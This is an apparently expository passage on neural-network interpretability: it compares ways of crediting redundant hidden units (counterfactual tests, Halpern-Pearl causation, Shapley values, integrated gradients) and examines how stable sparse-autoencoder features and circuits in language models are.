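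## Dividing credit among units that can replace one another

In the duplicates network, hidden units h1, h2 and h3 all copy the input x, and the output is min(1, h1 + h2). When x is 1, removing any one of the three doesn't change the output, so Green's guess about unit 123 would be right about each of them. But h3 isn't connected to the output, so only h1 and h2 could have turned it on.

Philosophers of causation have the same problem. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces it to a test that David Hume proposed in 1748 and David Lewis made precise in 1973. For Lewis, an event E causally depends on an event C if E would occur with C but not without it. Researchers apply this test when they remove a unit and look for a difference.

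The test fails in cases of overdetermination, where each of two or more causes would have produced the effect alone. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so its breaking depends on neither rock.

It also fails in cases of pre-emption, where one cause acts and so prevents another from acting. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, her rock breaks the bottle. But the bottle would still have broken without her throw, because Billy's rock would have hit it.

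The duplicates network is a case of overdetermination. In the backup network, the output is h1 + h2 and h2 makes up any shortfall in h1, which is a case of pre-emption.

### Chains of dependence

Lewis accepted that a cause can produce an effect that doesn't depend on it. Mueller reports that by 1986 Lewis required only a chain of dependences leading from the cause to the effect.

This works for the backup network. The signal that h1 sends along its connection to the output depends on h1, and the output depends on that signal, because if we cut the connection while h1 stays at 1, h2 stays at 0 and the output turns off. So a chain of dependence leads from h1 to the output. Cutting the connection like this measures h1's direct effect. In the duplicates network, cutting h1's connection does not change the output because h2 is still active, so there is no chain.

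Following chains of dependence can also lead us to false causes. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the boulder didn't save the hiker's life. The backup network has the same structure. Removing h1 makes h2 rise, and h2 then keeps the output on. If we followed the chain, we would wrongly conclude that removing h1 caused the output to be on.

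A unit can strongly affect a second unit that strongly affects the output, yet have almost no effect on the output itself. Mueller expects this to happen in most neural networks because each unit receives input from many others.

### Holding other units fixed

Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, repaired the test differently. They allow us to hold other variables fixed, even at values those variables didn't actually have, before asking whether the effect depends on a candidate. Roughly, the candidate is a cause if, under some such setting, the effect occurs when the candidate keeps its actual value but would not occur if the candidate took some other value.

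In the duplicates network with x = 1, we can hold h2 at 0. The output is then on if h1 is 1 and off if h1 is 0, so h1 is a cause. The same reasoning applies to h2, but no setting makes the output depend on h3.

In the backup network, the output again depends on h1 when we hold h2 at its actual value of 0. The unit h2 doesn't qualify. If we held h1 at 0, the output would depend on h2, but with h2 at its actual value of 0 the output would be off.

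Halpern's 2015 version of the definition lets us hold variables fixed only at their actual values. Under that version, h1 and h2 are a cause only as a pair, which fits the earlier conclusion that we can sometimes justify a group without justifying its members.

Causes can also come in degrees. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and blame*, define

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

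where k is the smallest number of other variables we must change before the effect depends on the candidate. In an example that Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, repeats, a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Five voters would have to switch before any one of the others became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result had been 6–5, each of the six would have a degree of 1.

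In the duplicates network, h1 and h2 each have a degree of 1/2, and h3 has a degree of 0 because it isn't a cause. In the backup network, h2 has a degree of 0, and h1 has a degree of 1 because holding h2 at its actual value is not a change.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment in which this measure predicted people's judgments of group members' responsibility better than a simple counterfactual test did. But the degrees are not shares of a whole, since in the 6–5 election they add up to 6 rather than 1.

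### Missed causes in network research

Mueller argues that researchers who remove components one at a time will systematically miss redundant ones, even if those components have different functions. For example, a neuron that detects geographical terms and one that detects political terms could both help predict country names, and narrow test data might make them look interchangeable.

Accepting a few missed units keeps the search manageable, but Mueller argues that the omissions may not be random, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. The resulting explanations would then be biased against the more redundantly encoded kinds.

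He classes the backup name movers and the Hydra effect as pre-emption, and says that simple ablation would find the first cause but not its backup. That is true only if the backup doesn't fully restore the output, or if the experimenter measures the direct effect. In the backup network, removing h1 doesn't change the output at all, so simple ablation misses both units.

Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet shown true overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them makes some difference. The six "an" units that Shilov and colleagues found come closer, though removing them doesn't show that any one would be enough alone. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports similar redundancy in transformers trained to sort. Removing certain components one at a time lowered accuracy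 by an average of 3.1 per cent, whereas removing them all lowered it by 43.8 per cent.

One of Mueller's remedies is to activate units as well as silence them. In the duplicates network with x = 0, setting h1 to 1 turns the output on, while setting h3 to 1 has no effect on it. Activating units one at a time can therefore distinguish a redundant unit from an idle one without testing combinations.

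Activating a unit doesn't distinguish h2 in the backup network from the irrelevant unit d added earlier, because setting either to 1 has the same effect on the output. If an output needs two units together, activating only one of them does nothing, while removing either one turns the output off. Mueller therefore recommends both activating and removing units.

### The Shapley value

We could divide credit fairly by measuring what each unit contributes when various other units are missing. Lloyd Shapley worked out how to do this in 1953 for players who earn a joint reward in a cooperative game. In a network, the units are the players and the reward is some measure of performance.

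Let V(S) be the performance when only the units in the group S are working, and let n be the number of units. The Shapley value of unit i is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum covers every group S that doesn't contain i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such groups with |S| members. So the formula averages unit i's contribution over all groups of each size, then averages over the sizes. The result equals the average improvement from restoring unit i when all units are first removed and then restored one at a time in a random order.

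For h1 in the duplicates network with x = 1, take V to be the output:

| Units already working | Improvement when h1 returns | Average for groups of that size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| h3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| h2 and h3 | 0 | 0 |

The average of 1, 1/2 and 0 is 1/2. By the same calculation h2 gets 1/2 and h3 gets 0.

The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

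- The shares add up to the total performance (assuming performance is zero with no units working).
- A unit that never makes a difference to any group gets nothing.
- Two units that make the same difference to every group get the same share.
- If we add two performance measures together, each unit's share of the sum is the sum of its shares.

These are reasonable conditions for sharing out a reward, but they discard information that matters for explaining a network. Suppose the output came on only if both h1 and h2 were active. Each would again get 1/2, although the network now needs both, while their degrees of responsibility would rise from 1/2 to 1. Similarly, the five middle units that "cat" turns on in Hinton and colleagues' word network would get a fifth each, whether the meaning needed one, four or all five of them.

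### Integrated gradients

Testing every group is impossible in a large network, so many researchers use gradients instead. In the duplicates network with x = 1, h1 + h2 is 2, which is well above the point where the output levels off. A small change in any of the three units does not change the output, so all three gradients are zero.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this problem by adding up the gradients along a path. They start from a baseline, such as a black image, and move in a straight line to the actual input. They designed the method to give credit to inputs, but we can apply the same formula to hidden activities. If h is the list of actual activities, h′ is the baseline and F is the output, unit i gets

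IGᵢ = (hᵢ − hᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(h′ + α(h − h′))/∂hᵢ dα

With a baseline of zero activity, all three units in the duplicates network have activity α at step α along the path, and the output is min(1, 2α). The gradient for h1 and h2 is 1 until α reaches 1/2 and 0 after that, so the integral for each is 1/2. The integral for h3 is 0 because its gradient is always 0.

These shares add up to the difference between the output and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness, so they depend on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is each unit's average activity of 0.5 instead of zero, the baseline output is already 1, so there is nothing to share and every unit gets 0. Shapley values based on mean ablation are also zero here for the same reason.

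The result also depends on all the units moving together. Arora and colleagues list several ways of adapting integrated gradients to hidden units, including one whose formula varies the activity of a single unit. In the duplicates network, this would raise h1 from 0 to 1 while h2 stayed at 1, and the gradient would be zero throughout. Adding up the slopes along such a path gives the effect of removing h1, so this version would miss redundant units as ablation does. Another version, called conductance, moves the network's input along the path, and the hidden units change with it. It gives the units credits of 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

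*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) mentions counterexamples to the original claim that integrated gradients is the only method satisfying its axioms. The paper shows that integrated gradients is unique under four other sets of axioms, within a certain class of methods. The axioms still don't settle which method to use, because someone who prefers another division of credit can reject one of them.

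### Credit for a silent unit

Shapley values and integrated gradients agree about the duplicates network but disagree about the backup network. When x = 1, h1 alone is enough to turn the output on. If h1 is removed, the resulting shortfall of 1 raises h2 to 1, which also turns the output on. So each unit's Shapley value is 1/2. But in the intact network h2's activity is 0, the same as its baseline, so integrated gradients assigns 0 to h2 and the full 1 to h1.

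| Measure, at x = 1 | h1 (duplicates) | h2 (duplicates) | h3 (duplicates) | h1 (backup) | h2 (backup) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient of the output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value, by ablation | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Integrated gradients, from zero | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

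The disagreement arises because ablation lets h2 change when h1 is removed, while integrated gradients over hidden activities treats h2 as independent of h1. The difference between averaging over groups and adding up gradients isn't really the cause. If we calculated Shapley values with each unit either frozen at its original activity or set to zero, h2 alone would leave the output at 0, and the values would be 1 for h1 and 0 for h2.

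Integrated gradients shows where the output came from on this occasion, and h2 contributed nothing to it. The Shapley value measures how much each unit can contribute when others may be missing. We should therefore use integrated gradients to explain why the output came on, and the Shapley value to explain why the network survives damage.

Integrated gradients gives 0 to both h2 and the irrelevant unit d, whereas the Shapley value is 1/2 for h2 and 0 for d. One way to tell them apart with integrated gradients is to recompute the gradients after removing h1, as Gong and colleagues do in one of the baselines for their method. Then h2 is active and gets full credit, while d still gets none.

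### Shapley values in working networks

Keinan and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, introduced the use of Shapley values to analyse lesions. Their method, multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, calculates each part's contribution from the results of lesioning many different combinations of parts. They tried it on a model of a biological neural system and on data from experiments in which researchers had temporarily deactivated parts of a brain. The method is better suited to such experiments and to artificial networks than to studies of patients, because a neuropsychologist can rarely choose which combinations of areas a patient loses.

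In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied the idea to Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 convolutional hidden units. They measured performance by accuracy on ImageNet and removed units by mean ablation, without retraining. They removed units in random orders rather than testing every group, and recorded how much accuracy fell after each removal. They stopped following an order once the network had practically failed, and concentrated their sampling on units that might belong to the top 100. Even with these shortcuts, the computation took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each.

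They then removed the units with the highest values:

| Units removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74 per cent |
| Top 10 | 38 per cent |
| Top 20 | 8 per cent |
| 20 at random | no change |

Ghorbani and Zou also calculated Shapley values for single classes, excluding units that were important for overall accuracy. Removing the top 40 units for zebras made the network much worse at recognising zebras but left its overall accuracy intact. One of these units responded to diagonal stripes. For each of the four classes they describe, the Shapley ranking was more effective for finding damaging sets of units than a ranking based on removing one unit at a time.

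A unit's share depends on what we measure. Ghorbani and Zou ranked units by their share of the network's ordinary accuracy, and again by their share of an attacker's success in fooling the network with slightly altered images. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.3. Some shares are negative. In a smaller network that judged gender from photographs of faces, removing the units with the most negative shares raised accuracy on black women's faces from 54.7 to 81.9 per cent.

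In a large network, duplicates may get much less than the half shares they get in the small example. Removing about 10 per cent of Inception-v3's units at random is enough to ruin its accuracy, and further removals then make no difference. As a rough model, suppose a network works normally until a tenth of its units are gone and then fails completely. If removing a unit without a substitute lowers accuracy by one percentage point, the unit gets credit for that point whenever it is among the first tenth removed, so it averages 0.1 points. If removing two duplicates lowers accuracy by one point only when both are gone, each gets credit only when both are among the first tenth removed and it is the second to go. The probability of that is 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 2, so each averages 0.005 points. A ranking by Shapley value could therefore still put duplicates far down the list.

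Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, used the same kind of analysis to separate idle units from useful ones. They trained networks with 200 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, some with a penalty on large weights and some without. In the penalised networks, removing the 40 units with the highest values reduced accuracy to chance, so the other 160 could not replace them. Removing those 160 all at once had no effect. If they had been backing one another up, accuracy would have fallen, so most of them were probably close to idle.

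They also studied Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with eight "experts" in each of its 32 layers. An expert is a large block of hidden units, and the model uses only some of the experts for each token. On a test of school mathematics, removing the 70 experts with the lowest values for arithmetic lowered accuracy by 14 per cent, about as much as removing a single important one. Removing only the lowest-ranked expert made the model slightly better.

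### Checking credit against removals

Researchers usually check a method of assigning credit that takes little compute by comparing its estimates with the effects of actual removals. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, did this for a motion-detecting network that models the fly's visual system and is wired according to a map of the connections between real neurons. Each of the network's 604 adjustable connection strengths applies to all the connections from one type of cell to another, so Dhawan could remove each one in turn and compare the results with the effects predicted from gradients.

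The predictions depended heavily on whether the gradient method was designed for the same replacement value used in the experiment. When Dhawan replaced a connection's signal with its average on other films, predictions from a gradient method designed for that replacement correlated at 0.87 with the measured effects. Predictions from the version designed for replacement by zero correlated at only 0.13. Both versions were good at picking out the most important connections, though even the better one's top 20 included only about 13 of the true top 20.

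The simple gradient method also agreed with the measured effects better than integrated gradients did, but this isn't a reason to prefer it for dividing credit. The effects were measured by removing one connection at a time, and in the duplicates network this test assigns no credit to a redundant unit. The simple gradient method matches that result perfectly, while integrated gradients assigns shares of 1/2 and so appears wrong by this test.

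Dhawan also tested whether the top-ranked connections could reproduce most of the network's behaviour without the rest. When he ranked them by their true individual effects, this took a median of 320 of the 604 connections. Knowing exactly what each connection does alone was therefore not enough to find a small sufficient set.

Evaluations of language models test whole sets of components. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) presents a benchmark for this and reports that attribution-based methods were among the best at finding the parts important for a task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), on a later competition based on the benchmark, reports that combining several methods helped, as did filtering out components with unstable contributions. This filtering might also remove backups, whose contributions vary with what other parts are doing.

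Arora and colleagues apply two tests to a set of neurons. Ablating everything outside the set should preserve the behaviour, and ablating the set itself should remove it. In the duplicates network, h1 alone passes the first test but fails the second, because h2 keeps the output on. Only the second test therefore detects the missing duplicate. For verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, sets of about 200 neurons came close to passing both tests. Arora and colleagues chose these neurons with a gradient method that replaces the model's non-linear steps with linear ones. The method needs one backward pass, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients, and it usually found better sets.

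### Whether a share of credit is a justification

h1's share of 1/2 is a reason to mention it in an explanation of the output, and h3's share of 0 is a reason to leave it out. Removing one unit at a time can't provide either reason.

But we can't tell what h1 is for from its share. Berwick's rule ATTACH-NOUN is justified by a particular kind of error that occurs without it, whereas a unit's share of overall accuracy is only an amount. Shares for separate classes are more informative. If a unit has a high share for zebras, we can expect errors on zebras without it. But we can't understand those errors until we know that the unit responds to diagonal stripes.

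The share also doesn't explain why there are two units instead of one. If we connect h3 to the output in the same way as h1 and h2, each gets 1/3. If we instead delete h2 permanently, h1 gets 1. The shares add up to the same total however many copies the network has, so we can't tell from them that it has too many.

To find out whether the network needs h2 as well as h1, we remove h2 and compare performance before and after. The difference is zero. We would be right to conclude from this simple counterfactual test that a second copy wasn't worth having, but wrong to conclude that h2 didn't help to turn the output on.

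A second copy of a unit is sometimes useful, for example when the copies are noisy and the network averages them. The noise is then a reason to have two copies instead of one, and a weaker reason to have a third, but not a reason to have any particular copy, since another equally noisy one would work as well.

A unit's share also applies only to one trained network, so a psychologist can't assume that a unit with a high share has a counterpart in other networks. Dhawan's fly models show how much can vary even when every unit stands for a known type of neuron, which is close to what Green asked for. In each of 50 models trained on the same task with the same wiring, he searched for a small set of cell types that would keep the motion-detecting cells tuned to roughly the same directions as in the full model. He found one in 25 models, and the sets differed, but all 25 sets included a cell type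 called Mi1. This is better evidence that this kind of model needs Mi1 than a high share in any single model would be.

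## Explaining with features and circuits instead of units

Green asks what justifies a hidden unit, but many people who study language models no longer try to explain them unit by unit. They look instead for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents, often as a pattern across many units, and for circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts and connections that carry out a particular task. If features and circuits are the right parts to use in explaining a network, unit 123 may not need a meaning of its own, just as a single letter in a word doesn't.

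Researchers first hoped to use individual neurons and attention heads as units of analysis, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues recall in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. Nelson Elhage and others proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that this happens because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by representing each feature as its own pattern of activity, with the patterns overlapping.

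### Three features in two units

Their toy model squeezes a list of features *x* into a smaller number of hidden units *h* and then tries to recover the list:

*h* = *Wx*

*y* = max(0, *W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Training adjusts the weights *W* and the biases *b* to bring *y* as close to *x* as possible. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains that the patterns can all be at right angles if the network represents no more features than it has hidden units. If it represents more, they have to overlap.

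Suppose there are three features and two hidden units, and the biases are zero. Feature 1 has the pattern (1, 0), feature 2 has (−0.5, 0.87) and feature 3 has (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, these patterns point 120 degrees apart. When only feature 2 is on, the hidden units take the values (−0.5, 0.87). The output for feature 2 is then (−0.5 × −0.5) + (0.87 × 0.87), which is about 1. The other two outputs would be about −0.5, but negative outputs are set to 0.

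| Feature on | Output, intact | Output without hidden unit 1 | Output without hidden unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.75, 0) | (0, 0.25, 0.25) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.75) | (0, 0.25, 0.25) |

The network needs both hidden units, but neither stands for a feature. Without hidden unit 1, it loses feature 1 completely and the other two partly. Without hidden unit 2, it can't tell feature 2 from feature 3. If we subtract the pattern (−0.5, 0.87) whenever feature 2 is on, the network loses only feature 2. Removing Green's grammar rule ATTACH-NOUN causes a similarly specific loss, but removing either hidden unit does not.

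The overlap causes errors when two or more features are on at once. With features 1 and 2 both on, the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and with all three on, the patterns cancel and the output is zero. Superposition works best for rare features because they are seldom on together. If each feature is on 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more are on in about 3 cases in 10,000, compared with half of all cases if each is on half the time.

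*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes a way to measure how crowded a toy network of this kind is by dividing the number of hidden units by the sum of the squared weights. In the example this gives 2/3, so there are two thirds of a hidden unit per feature.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and others expect superposition itself to generalise to real networks. Real layers often contain both polysemantic neurons and cleanly interpretable ones, as the toy model predicts. They are much less sure that the geometry, including neat arrangements like the three arrows, will generalise.

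### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

In the toy network we know the patterns because we chose them. To find them in a real network, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Leask and colleagues give the standard equations. For a list of activities *x*,

encoder: *f* = σ(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

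decoder: *x̂* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ*S*(*f*)

The encoder calculates how active each dictionary entry is, and the function σ keeps most of these activities at zero. The decoder multiplies each entry's pattern by its activity and adds up the results to approximate the original list. The first term of the loss is the squared error of this approximation, and the second is a penalty, weighted by λ, for using too many entries. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the *k* most active entries.

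We could build an autoencoder for the toy network by using the three patterns as its dictionary. Given the activities (−0.5, 0.87), the encoder would turn entry 2 on and leave the others off, and the decoder would return (−0.5, 0.87). A real autoencoder has to learn its dictionary from examples of activity, and the number of features isn't known in advance.

Researchers label an entry much as they label a neuron, by looking at what activates it. To test the label, they intervene on the entry's pattern *d*ᵢ:

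ablation: *x* − *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

steering: *x* + *c* × *d*ᵢ

They then run the rest of the model on the changed activity. If an entry stands for French, removing it should make the model worse at French but not at German, and adding it should make the model more likely to write French.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes several standard tests of this kind. One removes the entries associated with one class of text and checks that a classifier gets worse at that class but not at others. Another tries to change one attribute without changing unrelated ones. A third suppresses the entries for a whole subject to see whether the model loses only its knowledge of that subject.

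An entry that passes such a test has a job in Green's sense, and we know what goes wrong without it. But Green also asks why the theory should contain this entry instead of some other.

### Why this dictionary entry?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of a small language model, Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 entries and received the same data in the same order. They differed only in their random starting weights.

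Paulo and Belrose compared the dictionaries by pairing each entry in one with an entry in the other to maximise the average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two patterns, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner whether they matched entries by encoder weights or by decoder weights, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both cases. By this standard, the two dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their entries. In a larger model, Llama 3 8B, dictionaries with 131,000 entries shared only 30 per cent.

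Even with nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of an average dictionary's entries appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these entries had labels that predicted their activity well, so they could not be dismissed as noise. One responded to abbreviated names of places and institutions in legal citations, while its closest match in another dictionary responded to punctuation.

Ghosh and colleagues found that two dictionaries can both pass tests of what their features do while containing different features. They compared autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens of activity with a reference trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of the features closely matched the reference, though this rose to 29 per cent when the autoencoders were trained on 50 million tokens. Yet the autoencoder trained on the least data did about as well as the reference on the test that removes the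 features for one class. So if a feature passes an ablation test, we have a reason to mention it when we use that dictionary, but no reason to expect it in another.

They also prove that two training runs will converge on the same features given enough data, but only under certain conditions. One is that every best possible dictionary has the same entries, apart from their order. If several different dictionaries are equally good, more data won't determine which one a run learns.

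In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined which entries recur across 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. The autoencoders had 16,384 entries each and differed only in their starting weights. They called an entry stable if at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries had a similar one, and unstable if at most 5 per cent did. About 52 per cent were stable and 10 per cent unstable. This is more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, but the dictionaries were smaller and the test was more lenient because it compared only the decoder patterns.

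Gerasimov and colleagues also removed random sets of stable entries and compared the effect with removing sets of unstable entries four times as large, because unstable entries were active less often. Removing the stable entries did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. The unstable entries tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, while more of the stable ones responded to phrases and broader topics.

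Individual unstable entries rarely recurred, but together they covered a similar region of activity in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs often divide up the same region differently. Similarly, if two surveyors mapped the same field, one measuring distances north and east and the other north-east and north-west, both would describe the field correctly, but their individual measurements wouldn't match.

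To test whether this could happen, they made artificial data from 100 known features, 80 of them in distinct directions and 20 packed into a single plane. Autoencoders almost always recovered the 80. For the 20 in the plane, an entry from one run reappeared in another only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can occur, but doesn't prove that it explains every unstable entry in GPT-2. It suggests that we should sometimes posit the shared region instead of the entries that one run happened to find in it.

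In a control experiment, autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had hardly any stable entries, although automatic labels for their entries could still get high scores. A good label can therefore be misleading, whereas stability seems to depend on something the model learned. This gives us more reason to use a stable entry in an explanation than an entry with only a label. But all 96 autoencoders were trained on the same GPT-2, so we can't tell from this result whether another language model would have the same features.

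### Why this many entries?

Green mocked the idea that a network's success could be evidence for exactly 326 units. The number of dictionary entries is even more arbitrary, because the researcher chooses it after the network is finished, whereas the 326 units are part of the network itself.

Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary size is the right one. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (has no alternatives), complete (leaves nothing out) and atomic (contains nothing that can be broken down further). They trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, and found a problem with both the small and the large dictionaries.

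The small dictionaries were incomplete. To show this, Leask and colleagues inserted entries from the 1,536-entry dictionary into the 768-entry one. The reconstruction improved if an entry added new information, and got worse if it repeated information the small dictionary already had, because that information was then counted twice. The 657 entries without a close match in the small dictionary, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure", tended to improve the reconstruction.

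The entries in the large dictionaries weren't atomic. Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the patterns in a dictionary of 49,152 entries to see whether those patterns were combinations of simpler ones. An entry for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The decompositions account for only about 55 per cent of the variation in the patterns. But a language model given descriptions of an entry's parts picked the right entry out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

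The penalty for using many entries helps explain why large dictionaries contain combinations. In one of their examples, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six entries, one for each colour and each shape, so describing a blue square takes two entries. A larger dictionary can have nine entries, one for each coloured shape, so describing a blue square takes one. Suppose that every entry's pattern has length 1, the patterns for "blue" and "square" are at right angles, and the penalty is the sum of the activities. Describing a blue square with two entries then gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single "blue square" entry gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours the nine combinations, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

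The reconstruction error gives no natural point at which to stop enlarging the dictionary. It fell from 2.72 with 768 entries to 1.63 with 6,144, 1.21 with 49,152 and 1.14 with 98,304. A modeller who removes spare units from a network has the same problem in reverse, and has to choose an arbitrary tolerance for when to stop.

Agreement between runs is one possible guide, and it favours small dictionaries. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares pairs of dictionaries of the same size trained from different starting weights:

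| Entries in the dictionary | Entries with a match in the other run | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8 per cent |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0 per cent |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5 per cent |

The share of matched entries falls as the dictionary grows, but their number keeps rising. A researcher who chose 512 entries to get more agreement would miss thousands of features that appear repeatedly in larger dictionaries. This gives us a reason to include many specific entries, but not to choose a particular dictionary size.

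### Testing a circuit

A list of features doesn't explain how a network gets from its input to its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives this as the reason to study circuits too, because much of what a model does depends on how several parts interact across layers.

Researchers usually test a proposed circuit for sufficiency and necessity, as Arora and colleagues did with sets of neurons. The circuit is sufficient if the network still does the task without its other parts, and necessary if the network fails at the task without the circuit.

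A sufficiency test alone can mislead. In the backup network, hidden unit h2 takes over when we ablate h1, so the test accepts a circuit consisting only of h2, even though h2 is inactive in the intact network and contributes nothing to its output.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted how many explanations pass such tests in networks small enough to check exhaustively. In one network, which computed exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three units each, 85 different circuits gave the right answer in every case with the rest of the network removed.

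Each circuit also had many interpretations. Interpreting a unit as a logic gate meant dividing its range of activity into "off" and "on", and the same unit often allowed several divisions. For example, hidden unit C in Green's five-unit network has an activity of 0 when both inputs are off, 0.3 when only B is on, 0.5 when only A is on and 0.8 when both are on.

| C counts as on if its activity is above | Inputs for which C is then on | C's apparent function |
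|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | A alone, B alone, both | "A or B" |
| 0.4 | A alone, both | "A" |
| 0.65 | both | "A and B" |

Hidden unit D allows the same three readings, so there are nine combinations. The output copies A, which rules out the four combinations in which neither unit reads as "A", because then the output could not distinguish A alone from B alone. That leaves five. We know every weight in this network and what happens if we remove either unit, but we still can't say which logical function C computes.

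In the network that Méloux and colleagues studied, the 85 circuits had an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The researchers also worked in the opposite direction. They started with two candidate algorithms for exclusive-or, then changed the activity in parts of the network to find those that behaved like the algorithms' steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

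The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network in this comparison had just one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but only up to four gates.

These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement. Two explanations count as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in slightly different places, and the 85 circuits only had to pass a sufficiency test. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, such as requiring a causal reason for leaving a part out. They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would be enough, since two very different explanations may differ in size by a single unit.

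### Circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a large language model, so researchers look for counterexamples. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a counterexample as two circuits that each nearly reproduce the full model's performance but share few connections. It measures overlap by dividing the number of shared connections by the total number of distinct connections across the two circuits. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 10, the overlap is 10 ÷ 190, or about 5 per cent.

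*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) mentions earlier work that found such circuits in large models, including a very small circuit in which no single connection was indispensable. Its own experiments test every subset of selected groups of neurons from pretrained models, using questions in ordinary language. This is feasible only for small groups, since even ten neurons have 1,023 non-empty subsets. Alternative circuits were common when the model had low confidence in its answer and less common when it had high confidence. If this holds up, the toy networks may exaggerate the problem for high-confidence answers. But zero ablation and resampling gave completely different results for the same neurons, so the choice of replacement value affects the result here too.

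Several circuits may also be copies of one method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that models sometimes run several imperfect copies of an algorithm in parallel, and that Llama-2 7B has interchangeable pathways that write the same answer. If the circuits are copies, we could justify the method without choosing between them, as we could with the two units in the duplicates network. The paper also cites evidence that models run different algorithms side by side, so we can't assume that two circuits for one task use the same method.

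*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adds two requirements. A circuit should be consistent, meaning that mostly the same parts recur across examples of a task, and specific, meaning that unrelated tasks have different circuits. In five language models, circuits made of whole components such as MLP layers were consistent but not specific, because much the same layers appeared whatever the task. Circuits made of individual neurons did differ between tasks, but they also varied between examples of the same task. This makes it harder to justify unit 123 by its place in a circuit, because the neurons that matter for one sentence may not matter for the next sentence of the same kind.

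### Networks built to have small circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models to be easier to explain instead of trying to explain ordinary ones. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in a thousand was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

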